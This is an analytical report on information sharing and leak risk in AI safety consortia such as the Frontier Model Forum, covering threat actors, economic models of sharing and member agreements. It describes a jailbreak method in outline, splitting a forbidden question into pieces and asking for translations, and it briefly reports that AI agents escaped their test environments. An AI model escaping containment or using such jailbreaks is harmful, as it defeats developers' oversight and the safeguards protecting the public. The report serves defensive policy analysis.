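# Trust and information security in multi-company AI safety consortia

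## What AI safety consortia share, and whom their members have to worry about

An AI safety consortium is a standing arrangement in which several organisations share safety research, information or infrastructure under agreed rules. Its members usually include frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models and compete for customers, staff and investment. Other members may be chip makers, security firms, universities or government bodies. The best-known example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that several frontier developers founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attacks on those models, and dangerous capabilities they discover in them.

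Sharing of this kind differs from incident reporting. A company usually reports an incident to a regulator because a law requires it, and the information goes one way. It shares with its peers by choice and expects something in return. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) draws this distinction and adds that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Before sharing anything, a member therefore has to consider what would happen if the material got out, and which recipients might let it out or use it for something else.

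### What members share, ranked by the harm of a leak

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange three kinds of report, which its *FMF Information Sharing* describes with examples. Reports on vulnerabilities cover jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in training data). Reports on threats cover who is trying to break in, how, and what technical traces they leave. Reports on "capabilities of concern" cover a model's ability to contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or to hacking, or to act without human direction.

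Other bodies share more than reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops measurement methods, runs a consortium and tells applicants that members should contribute expertise, models, data and infrastructure. Much of that supports evaluation, including the test questions, scoring methods and documentation people use to measure what an AI system does. The Coalition for Secure AI, which Google's cloud security chief introduced in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Venables), works on shared code and methods. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, the competitors OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement in autumn 2026 to stress-test each other's commercial models through an API, the interface by which outside software sends queries to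 a model. Both companies would promise not to keep the other's data.

The Forum lists its categories without ranking them by the harm a leak would do, so the order below is a judgement. It depends on how much damage a stranger could do with the material and whether the owner could undo the leak. The amount of detail can also move an item up or down several places.

1. Model access, where it reaches the weights. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model, strip out its safeguards and keep it for good. Access through an API is far less dangerous, because the owner can close a stolen account. Even so, someone who holds the account for long enough can train another model on the answers, against the owner's terms. The industry calls this adversarial distillation. The Forum's executive director explained the danger to a US House subcommittee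 in Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*: the copy acquires the original's capabilities but not its safeguards.
2. Dangerous-capability findings. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a step towards a pathogen would teach a reader what to ask. The developer can block that request in its own model, but it can't take the knowledge back. A bare statement that a model passed some threshold would do the public little harm, though a competitor might find it very interesting.
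3. Jailbreak collections. These work until developers repair the weakness. One jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so a leak can hurt members that contributed nothing to the collection. Where a developer has released a model's weights openly, no repair reaches the copies that people have already downloaded.
4. Attack reports. A leaked report shows the attackers that someone has noticed them, and which traces gave them away. It also embarrasses the victim. The damage fades as attackers change their methods, unless the report describes a hole that nobody has closed yet, in which case it belongs higher up.
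5. Evaluation data. Once test questions circulate, developers may train on them, by accident or otherwise, and the scores stop measuring anything. The usual cost is a spoiled test and the price of writing another. Question sets about weapons are an exception and belong with the capability findings.
6. Common code. Most of it is public already, so a leak costs nothing. What members have to fear here is an unnoticed alteration, which everyone then installs. Shared hosting has no fixed place in the order: a server is as sensitive as the most sensitive thing on it.

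### The main bodies

The bodies differ above all in how many other organisations a member has to trust. The Frontier Model Forum had six members in June 2026, and they fund it through fees and fill its operating board, according to its *Our mission*. At the other extreme, the consortium at NIST began with more than 280 organisations, according to NIST. Its first members included Anthropic and Apple, but also Bank of America and a technology institute belonging to the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation (NIST, 2024). NIST renamed the consortium and called for new members in May 2026.

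Two of the bodies date from 2026 and are easily confused because of the acronyms SAFE and SAFA. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker NVIDIA launched in July, has proposed a confidential channel for AI security incidents called SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange). SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) dates that proposal to one week after the alliance formed. Techzine reports that by September NVIDIA was stepping back so that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, could serve as the alliance's neutral host. SAFA, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is a self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027. The name and timetable come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier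 AI*, relays that report without independent confirmation. OpenAI has said publicly that it was working on a standards body with the other two, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) records. DailyAI's *Big Tech AI names join the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* (2024) describes that coalition's hosting and shared output.

| Body | Members | What they share | Who runs it | Source |
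|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (June 2026) | Reports on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | An executive director, under a board of member firms | Meserole; Frontier Model Forum |
| NIST AI Consortium | More than 280 organisations at its start; still admitting others (October 2026) | Expertise, test methods, data, models, infrastructure | NIST, a US government agency | NIST; NIST |
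| MLCommons | Companies and universities | Benchmarks and test data | An independent non-profit | — |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Founders include Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and Cohere (2024) | Open-source methods, frameworks and tools | OASIS, a standards body, is the host | Venables; DailyAI |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 120 organisations (August 2026) | Open security tools; incident reports, if SAFE goes ahead | Linux Foundation, taking over from NVIDIA (September 2026) | SiliconANGLE; Techzine |
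| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the planners | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | No one yet; the plan has no government oversight | Stan |

The memberships overlap a good deal. Anthropic belongs to the Forum, joined the NIST consortium in its first round, helped found the Coalition for Secure AI and is helping to plan SAFA. Its staff may therefore discuss one weakness with five competitors under one set of rules, and a related test method with hundreds of organisations under another. The Forum's six members do not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so a warning circulated there may not reach them. The Forum is working to bring in other frontier companies.

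### Rivals, leaks and states

Four restraints keep a consortium member from misusing what it receives. Its reputation would suffer. The others would stop sharing with it, which is the restraint of reciprocity. They could sue it for breach of contract. And some misuse breaks the law whatever the contract says. All four work by making misuse expensive, so a rough sum can hold them together. Let G be what a member would gain by misusing the material, L what it would lose if the others found out, and q the chance that they do. The member has a selfish reason to behave as long as

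q × L > G.

If misuse would earn a company $10 million and discovery would cost it $200 million (both figures are invented), any chance of discovery above 5% should be enough to deter misuse.

The first concern is a rival firm that wants a commercial edge. Its sales team could use a report of a jailbreak in a competitor's model. A capability finding hints at what the competitor will release next, and a description of a working safeguard may save months of research. All four restraints apply to such a firm, because it has a reputation to protect and assets that a court can reach, it signed the contract, and it will want next year's reports. L is therefore large, but q is low. A company that learns from a shared report which line of research pays off doesn't have to copy anything, and outsiders can't easily show where the idea came from. The Forum's agreement limits the purposes for which recipients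 may use shared material, but a breach of that limit is much harder to detect than a breach of secrecy.

Law is also an awkward restraint because it can deter honest members from sharing information. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from coordinating, so a cautious legal department may block a harmless exchange. Meserole told Congress that effective sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control laws permit.

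A leak can be accidental, as when an employee sends a file to the wrong address or a supplier that stores data for several competitors loses it. The calculation above does not apply to accidents, since nobody weighed gains and losses beforehand. The restraints can still give the employer a reason to train its staff, limit their access and choose its suppliers with care. That reason is weaker when several members hold the same document, because each can plausibly blame the others. It is also weaker with suppliers, who may never have signed the consortium's agreement and may owe duties only to the member that pays them.

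An insider is a person with authorised access who chooses to misuse it. Most insiders could lose their career and their liberty, so employment law and criminal law deter them to some extent. But an insider who acts out of conviction or resentment may have already accepted that loss.

The remaining threat is a state actor, meaning a government body, or a person or organisation acting for one, openly or covertly. NIST also fits this definition, but it acts openly, so members know whom they are dealing with and under what terms. A covert state actor may want secrets, such as model weights, unrepaired weaknesses, or a list of which of its hacking operations the companies have spotted. Or it may want covert influence, which means shaping shared standards, code, data or decisions while hiding whose interest is served.

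States have the motive. Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents throughout their cyber attacks, from reconnaissance to data theft. Those attackers worked from outside, so his testimony doesn't show that any government has placed someone inside a consortium. The case for worrying about that needs other evidence.

In general, every term of the sum changes for the worse when a government is involved. A government doesn't measure G in revenue, and it can wait for years. Its people are trained to hide, so q falls, and it falls furthest where the aim is influence, because someone who attends the meetings, writes good code and argues for a slightly weaker requirement has done nothing that looks wrong. Someone else bears most of L. If the other members discover the agent, the firm that unknowingly employed them loses its good name and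 perhaps its membership, while the government loses one placement.

Reciprocity is no better a safeguard against states. A state planning a single large theft doesn't mind being expelled afterwards, and one that wants lasting influence will contribute generously, which reciprocity rewards. Contracts don't bind the government behind an agent, because it hasn't signed them. The agent can be prosecuted, but only if the police find them in a country willing to do so. A government can also order a company on its own territory to hand over material, in which case the law favours disclosure.

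Governments sometimes hold back for fear of diplomatic embarrassment or sanctions, and their agents fear prison, but a consortium controls none of these. It can control who joins and what each person can access. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says that NIST screens every applicant and requires each organisation to name everyone who takes part, even informally. This screening is better at stopping a suspicious applicant than at noticing a respected employee whom someone recruits to spy two years later.

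The threats overlap. A foreign intelligence service may pay an insider or break into a careless supplier, and a rival firm may answer to a government. Members who discover that their material has leaked often can't tell which of these happened, so they don't know whether to call a lawyer, a security engineer or the police.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the first year of sharing, the Forum's members mainly exchanged reports. During 2026 the companies came under pressure to share more. Frontier models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of that skill, although Meserole stressed that this followed a long trend. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed that outsiders should test frontier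 models before release. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI then each disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments.

Fladgate lists what followed in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on safety standards and a narrow antitrust waiver to permit it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. Under his proposal, companies that have known each other mainly as competitors would move from sharing attack reports towards sharing model access, which is closer to the top of the ranking. But Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions. Anthropic itself decided not to submit one of its new models to Britain's AI safety institute for testing before release.

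There are several kinds of evidence on whether sharing among such parties can work, but little of it comes from AI consortia. Economists have modelled when competitors gain by sharing. Some consortia publish their agreements or membership rules, and lawyers have analysed what competition and disclosure laws allow. The longest records of sharing in practice come from cybersecurity, particularly from information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which firms in the same sector exchange threat reports. Case reports describe leaks, thefts and planted code, but only those that were detected. Engineers have tested ways to compute on data without revealing it.

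Most of the evidence about the AI consortia comes from the consortia themselves. The Frontier Model Forum calls the results of its first year of sharing "promising" and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. Its brief contains no count of reports, no worked example and no mention of misuse. A member that caught a competitor misusing its reports would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

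## Theory: when rivals gain from sharing, and how large the circle should be

A consortium can fail without any leak or betrayal if its members share very little information. Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Their models usually have two firms and deal with ordinary computer security. They are useful because they show which assumptions a claim about sharing depends on. Several of those assumptions no longer hold if a member is hostile.

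### Why each firm would rather receive than send

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, imagine two firms that each protect one set of confidential data. A firm spends x on security and would lose L if someone broke in. Its partner spends X and passes on a fraction θ (theta, between 0 and 1) of the benefit. The firm chooses x to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

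P(x, θX) × L + x

P, the probability of a break-in, falls as the firm spends more on security and as its partner shares more, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before.

One of the paper's illustrative functions is P = 1 / ((x + 1)(θX + 1)). Suppose a break-in would cost either firm 100 (an invented figure). Without sharing, each firm does best to spend 9, which leaves a 10% chance of a break-in and a total expected cost of 19. If an enforceable agreement obliges both to share three quarters of what they know, each spends 4, the chance of a break-in drops to 5%, and each firm's total expected cost falls to 9.

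Problems arise if the firms can choose how much to share. Suppose firm A stops sharing, and firm B notices before it sets its budget. B no longer receives anything from A, so it goes back to spending 9. But B still passes on three quarters of the benefit of that larger sum, so A receives more than before and its cost falls from 9 to about 6.2, while B's cost goes back up to 19. When a firm shares, its partner can spend less, and the firm then gets less back. B has the same incentive to withhold, which economists call free-riding, and the only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which neither firm gains by changing its own) is one where nobody shares.

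Sharing doesn't always improve security, either. Gordon and colleagues give another example in which a firm responds to its partner's help by cutting its own security budget so far that the chance of a break-in rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still gains, because it saves more than its expected losses increase. Others may be worse off, since a break-in at an AI company could hurt many people and the model counts only the two firms' losses.

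Their remedy is for the consortium to bill each member for the losses the other members suffer, and to pay back a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Each firm then cares as much about break-ins at other members as about its own. The consortium would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects risk. It is also hard to picture six AI companies agreeing to pay for one another's break-ins.

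This model doesn't cover hostile members. Gordon and colleagues assume that neither firm profits from the other's misfortune, which they say lets them concentrate on subtler obstacles. A rival that picks up the victim's customers would break that assumption, and so would a state that wants the victim's secrets. The worst a member can do in the model is send nothing, because θ cannot go below zero, whereas a real enemy could send false reports. The model also leaves out the possibility that what a firm reveals makes it easier to attack, which is plainly wrong for an unrepaired weakness in an AI model.

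### When the firms want the same customers

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, bring in competition for customers. Two firms sell similar products. Each first decides how much to invest in security and what fraction of its security information to share, and then sets its price. A firm's sales are

a − b₁ × (own price) + b₂ × (rival's price) + B

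where a is the demand it starts with, and b₂ is larger when customers regard the two products as close substitutes. B is the effect of security on sales:

B = t − rT + dTS − g

The firm's own investment, t, attracts customers. The rival's investment, T, draws some of them away, scaled by a fraction r. The rival also shares a fraction S of its information, which makes customers more confident in this firm too, by an amount that depends on d. The last term, g, is the cost of leaks, which grows with the amount the firm itself shares. One reason to include this term was a dispute in January 2003, when the security firm NGSS broke with CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws, and accused it of passing NGSS's findings to third parties.

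Gal-Or and Ghose find, surprisingly, that closer competitors may share more. If firm A shares more, firm B's product becomes more attractive and B can raise its price. A then faces less pressure to keep its own price low, which benefits A most when the products are close substitutes. This mechanism may concern competition authorities, but Gal-Or and Ghose find that society gains from the sharing, provided that the firms don't go on to fix prices.

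A simplified version shows what the result depends on. Hold investment fixed and let the leak cost be ks², where s is the fraction the firm shares and k says how much leaks hurt. The condition Gal-Or and Ghose derive for the best level of sharing then becomes

s = (b₂ / b₁) × dt / 4k

With the invented values b₂/b₁ = 0.8, d = 0.5, t = 1 and k = 0.2, each firm shares half of what it knows. If leaks hurt twice as much, it shares a quarter. If d is zero, as it may well be for a confidential exchange that customers have never heard of, it shares nothing. Firms that don't compete at all (b₂ = 0) also share nothing, so the result depends heavily on prices.

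Gal-Or and Ghose reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Gordon and colleagues. In their main model, when one firm shares more, the other shares and invests more. If one firm commits first, both share more than if they had decided simultaneously. But the conclusion weakens when security costs grow with sales. Shared information then lowers the rival's costs, the rival cuts its prices, and firms again have a reason to hold back. AI companies that screen every query for dangerous requests may be in that position. Which model fits them better is a factual question, better tested with records of how much members of real exchanges contribute than with more theory.

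A hostile member undermines this model in a different way. The model makes the cost of leaks depend on how much a firm shares, but a hostile recipient chooses whether to leak. In the model, a firm gains from sharing because its rival raises prices when it can, which a company subsidised by a government to win market share need not do. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that whatever firms share is true, and concede that without further incentives firms might have reason to lie.

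### How much trust is enough

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warn that AI companies might all prefer to develop AI more carefully, but that each fears losing ground if it does so alone. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, little to lose by cooperating when the other side doesn't, little to gain by not cooperating when the other side does, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

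A standard two-player game shows how the conditions fit together. Let c be a company's estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate. It should cooperate if

c × (both cooperate) + (1 − c) × (it cooperates alone) > c × (only the other cooperates) + (1 − c) × (neither does)

where each bracket stands for what the company would get. Put in some invented payoffs: 10 if both cooperate, −5 if it cooperates alone, 8 if it exploits the other, and 0 if neither cooperates. The company then needs to be more than 71% confident in the other. If the loss from being exploited shrinks from 5 to 2, it needs only 50%. So access limits, redaction and similar safeguards can stand in for some of the trust that rivals lack. They can't do everything. If exploiting the other side pays 12 rather than 8, no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice.

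For most of their analysis, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but treat it as a kind of worst case because a company's other motives will generally push it towards caution. That is reasonable for Google or Anthropic, but a consortium that a state actor may have joined has a worse case to consider than members who only want profit.

### What rivals should know about one another's progress

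Some safety reports also reveal how far ahead a company is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such knowledge affects a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly from 0 to μ (mu) and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. The parameter e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

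If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. If everyone knows everything, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a narrow lead means very little safety. In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the bigger risks. For two teams the formulas give these chances of disaster:

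| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

It is always safest if no team knows how far along any team is, including itself, but a consortium can't arrange this because companies have at least some idea of their own progress. The practical choice is therefore between the last two columns, and it depends on how hostile the teams are. Skilled teams that are bitter rivals do better not knowing one another's position, while milder rivals may do better knowing it.

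The finding applies only to information about who is ahead. Rivals learn little about that from a jailbreak report. They learn a good deal from a report that a model has just become able to plan a cyber attack without help, and the Frontier Model Forum's exchange covers such capabilities. Companies could limit the damage by reporting the danger and leaving out the date, the model's size and the training method. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. They recommend trust and shared discoveries to reduce enmity, which lowers the risk in every version of their model.

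The model's harshest assumption is that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, include luck in a similar model of states racing for a military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. They also find that learning rivals' capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but is dangerous if they discover they are close. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no finish line, only a continual effort to stay ahead. They think there would still be pressure to cut corners if moving first brought at least a moderate advantage.

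When several companies have similar models and each is convinced that a few months' lead will be decisive, they are among the worst groups to share news of their progress with one another, but this doesn't justify withholding a warning about a jailbreak.

### How many members: an example with invented numbers

All these models leave out a question any consortium has to answer, which is how many organisations to let in. Each new member brings knowledge, and is also one more place from which a secret can escape. If each member leaks independently with probability p in a year, the chance of at least one leak among n members is

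1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 2% and a leak causes a loss of 100. The first member adds a benefit of 20, the second 10, and the nth 20/n. This assumes that the best-informed companies join first and that later ones increasingly repeat information the circle already has. The net value of the circle is its total benefit minus 100 times the chance of a leak.

| Members | Chance of a leak in a year | Total benefit | Net value |
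|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| 6 | 11% | 49.0 | 37.6 |
| 12 | 22% | 62.1 | 40.5 |
| 30 | 45% | 79.9 | 34.4 |
| 126 | 92% | 108.3 | 16.2 |
| 290 | 99.7% | 125.0 | 25.3 |
| 632 | over 99.9% | 140.5 | 40.5 |

The circle's net value peaks at 12 members, falls to its lowest point at 126, and doesn't exceed the first peak until there are 632. The thirteenth member brings a benefit of 1.54 but adds 1.57 to the expected loss, so including it slightly lowers the net value. From the 127th member on, each addition raises the value again, because the secret has very probably leaked already and another member adds little to the expected loss.

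A circle of a hundred or so therefore loses nearly as much secrecy as publication would, but reaches only a small part of the readership. If ten thousand organisations read a published finding and the benefits continue to shrink at the same rate, the net value is about 96 after subtracting the full 100 for the loss of secrecy. In this example, a small circle or open publication is better than anything in between.

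The exact sizes mean little, but the factors that change them matter. If p is 1% instead of 2%, the best small circle has 25 members, so better security at each member allows a larger circle. Secrets that must be kept longer call for a smaller circle, because a five-year secret is as likely to leak from six members as a one-year secret is from thirty.

The harm from a leak matters most. If it is below about 54, the dip disappears and every extra member helps. At 400, the best circle has two members. At 1,000, even a second member does more harm than good, and publication would have to reach more people than there are on Earth to be worthwhile. One consortium may therefore need several circles of different sizes. The example is not an argument against the large consortium at NIST, since leaked test methods and documentation would do little damage.

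**Correlated leaks.** Members may use the same cloud provider or contractor, in which case their leaks aren't independent. If all the members' risk comes from one supplier that leaks with probability 2%, the chance of a leak is 2% however many members there are, so a larger circle is always better. If half of each member's risk comes from the shared supplier, the best small circle has about 25 members instead of 12.

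This result appears to favor putting everything in one place only because the example assumes a loss of 100 from any leak. A thief who gets into a shared supplier may take what every member has contributed. If that causes a loss of 1,000 and has a 1% probability, it reduces the value of the 25-member circle by about 9. A new platform set up by the consortium also adds a risk, even when there are only two members.

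If someone joins in order to steal, the chance that they leak is close to 100% rather than 2%, and the value of a 12-member circle falls from 40.5 to about −38. A circle with such an infiltrator needs 83 members to break even. Thousands of people who could have used its secrets for defence still don't have them, even though the party that most wanted them does.

A company that keeps its findings to itself scores 18 on the same scale, so joining the circle of 12 makes sense only while the chance of an infiltrator is below roughly 29%. Infiltrators look for the member with the weakest checks, so the average member's security is a poor guide to the risk. Unless the consortium can trace a leak to its source, members may go on sending reports for years, taking a new loss with each one. A small circle is easier to vet, but each seat in it is also more valuable to an infiltrator.

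### Closed sharing or publication

If a mid-sized group is such a poor choice, companies could publish their safety findings instead. Publication reaches the companies that a consortium leaves out, leaves an infiltrator nothing to steal, and lets outsiders find mistakes. It may also strengthen the commercial reasons for building safe products. Askell and colleagues argue that customers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, so they can't reward the companies that take more care. Confidential reports between rivals don't help customers make that judgment.

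Detailed accounts of how a model helped with a step towards a weapon are too dangerous to publish. The worked example doesn't account for this, because it treats a leak and publication as equally bad. If one foreign intelligence service steals a recipe for a pathogen, the disaster is limited, because the service may have good reasons not to use the recipe or pass it on. Publication would also give it to people who have no such reasons. For material like this, the curve has no upturn at its right-hand end.

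But the objection covers less than companies may be tempted to claim. A developer can often publish the conclusion, the method of measurement and the safeguard while withholding the prompts and laboratory details. Many other findings are dangerous only until someone fixes the weakness. If the fix takes three months, a circle of 12 has about a 6% chance of a leak in that time, against 22% over a full year. For an ordinary jailbreak, it is sensible to tell the few companies that can fix it, wait for the fix, and then publish. The finding then goes straight from a small circle to the public, skipping the middle of the curve. This approach works less well for models whose weights are already public.

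Commercial value is a reason to share a safety method with one chosen partner or with no one, rather than with a whole consortium. A company may not want to publish a method that reveals how it trains its models. But the readers most able to exploit that information are its direct competitors, and in a body like the Frontier Model Forum those are the other members. If a finding is too valuable to publish, it is probably too valuable to give to five rivals, unless members actually follow the rules on permitted use.

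Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues for direct partnerships between laboratories. He accepts that a body such as the Forum can help with principles and some exchange of information, but thinks two laboratories working directly can make binding commitments and share expertise in more depth. For example, they could share computing power for safety work and test each other's models, which may catch dangers that a developer's own staff overlook. OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement of this kind in autumn 2026.

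The commercial argument for a closed circle is that it can require members to contribute in return for what they receive. Anyone can read a published paper without contributing, so publication invites free-riding. A consortium can expel a member that never shares anything, but it first has to notice, and a member with nothing to report looks much like one that is holding back. Free-riding matters more when findings are expensive to produce. A company will fix its own jailbreaks whether or not others reciprocate, and it loses little by describing the fix afterwards. But it might cut back an expensive programme of weapons-related testing if competitors could simply wait for the results.

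Most methods for testing and training safer models should therefore be public, as should jailbreaks that have been fixed. Unfixed weaknesses and reports of current attacks should stay within a small circle until the weaknesses are fixed and the attacks are over. The details of dangerous capabilities should go to even fewer people, perhaps one partner and a government body that can act on them. Any such scheme is weakest at the move from the closed circle to publication, because once a weakness is fixed, publishing it brings members little besides embarrassment and questions from customers. Members should agree on the publication date before they know what the report contains.

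## What the published agreements say about membership, use and control

In the economists' models, sharing becomes worthwhile once an agreement obliges companies to share and someone can enforce it. Three AI consortia have enough on the public record to compare what their members promise and who could enforce those promises: the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement is in force; SAFE, which exists as a draft; and SAFA, which is still a plan.

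Published documents show what the rules are, but they are poor evidence of how companies behave, since a company can ignore a strict agreement or behave well under a vague one. The documents are also incomplete. The Forum has published descriptions of its agreement but not the agreement itself. SAFE's text is a draft that was released for comment in August 2026, and any of it may change. SAFA has no published charter.

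### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All of the Frontier Model Forum's member firms had signed its information-sharing agreement by the time the Forum announced it in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to settle the scope and put legal protections in place. The announcement names no signatories, but the issue brief of May 2026 confirms that all six current members take part. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum mentions no minimum contribution. A member could therefore free-ride, as Gordon and colleagues predicted, by receiving reports and never sharing any, without breaking a published rule.

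Anything a member shares must fit one of the three categories described earlier, which are defined more narrowly than their names suggest: vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities of concern. "Threats" means threats of unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them. An attempt to steal model weights is covered, but using a chatbot within its ordinary limits to write fraudulent letters probably isn't, because no model is attacked. Capabilities count only if they could cause large-scale harm to society. Biased hiring advice seems to fall outside all three categories, as do prices, customers and launch dates, which could raise competition-law concerns if members shared them.

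The Frontier Model Forum defends the narrow scope by arguing that reports should reach the teams that build the fixes, and that people stop paying attention to a channel full of low-value material. A narrow scope also limits what a dishonest member can collect.

The Forum also restricts what recipients may do with a report, listing nine permitted uses. The grouping here is not the Forum's.

| Group | Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
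|---|---|---|
| Defending systems | Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build profiles of attackers |
| | Monitoring and detection systems | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| | Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| | Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |
| | Incident response | Prepare plans and countermeasures in advance |
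| Building and testing models | Safe development of models | Change safety-specific training, for instance with synthetic examples |
| | Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) |
| | Safety research | Advance research and enable independent evaluations of capability and safety |
| Setting internal rules | Safety guidance | Write policies and compliance procedures |

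The five defensive uses are the hardest to abuse, because a company that repairs its own systems takes nothing from anyone else. The Forum's wording also explicitly limits each of them to safety and security, or to the company's own security. The uses in the middle group are easier to abuse. For example, training a model to resist jailbreaks makes it safer, but also easier to sell to customers such as banks. "Safety research" has the loosest wording of the nine uses, so a company that wanted to stretch the rules would probably start there. It includes evaluations of capability and is not qualified by "only" or "limited to".

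### One jailbreak, from discovery to use

Suppose testers at company A find that their model will answer a forbidden question if a user splits it into harmless-looking pieces and asks for a translation of each. This is a weakness in a safeguard, so it fits the first category. Company A may report it but doesn't have to. It chooses to, and company B receives the report.

B's safety team may now try the trick on B's own model and, if it works, generate several thousand similar conversations and train the model to refuse them. The team may add a filter that reassembles split questions before the model answers. It may also watch for customers who attempt the trick, note which accounts they use, and prepare instructions for the night shift in case someone succeeds. Researchers at B may study why translation weakens the model's refusals. All of this falls within the nine uses.

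The Forum says that recipients may use the information only within the nine permitted categories, so any other use is forbidden. For example, B's sales staff may not show the jailbreak to a customer who is choosing between A and B, because winning a contract is not one of the nine. B also may not use the jailbreak to extract answers from A's model and train a competing product on them, and its product managers may not search the report for hints about features A is developing.

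Other cases are harder to settle. It is unclear whether B may try the jailbreak on A's public model to check that A has fixed it. The wording on vulnerability assessments covers only an organisation's own systems, but the wording on model evaluations has no such limit, so B could claim that it was carrying out an evaluation. It is also unclear whether B's researchers may publish what they learn. Advancing safety research is a permitted use, but publication would defeat the confidentiality that A presumably expected. A similar problem arises when an engineer works on both safety training and the main product, because she can't forget during product work that A's model handles translation in an unusual way.

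There is also no obvious way to reverse a permitted use. If B leaves the Forum a year later, it can delete A's report, but its model will already have learned from the examples. A contract could require B to delete the file but could hardly require it to retrain the model.

### What the Forum keeps private

The agreement's text is not public, and neither are the penalties for misuse, any right to audit a recipient, the grounds and procedure for expulsion, or the steps the Forum would take if it suspected a member. The Forum's descriptions also leave out practical details that would decide many disputes, including which employees may open a report, whether contractors may see it, how long a recipient may keep it, and whether the company that sent it can restrict its use further.

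The agreement itself may cover all of these. The Forum writes that it built a "legal and technical architecture" to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, and six large legal departments are unlikely to have signed a contract with no clause on breach. Members can read any penalties and be deterred by them, but outsiders can't judge whether they are adequate. In the earlier inequality, q × L > G, audit rights would raise q (the chance of getting caught) and penalties would raise L (the loss that follows), but outsiders don't know either value.

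The Forum has a good reason to keep some of this private, because a published account of how it looks for leaks would help a thief avoid detection. But that reason doesn't extend to basic questions, such as whether a member under suspicion continues to receive reports. Knowing that the Forum suspends suspects would be of little use to an infiltrator, but it would matter to a company deciding whether to share information.

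### Who runs the Forum, and who may join

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, and says it does not lobby. Its member firms fill the operating board. According to the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders also promised an advisory board, drawn from a range of backgrounds, within months of the 2023 launch. A later page on the Forum's mission still described the advisory board in the future tense. That board would inform the Forum's work, so the votes would stay with the companies.

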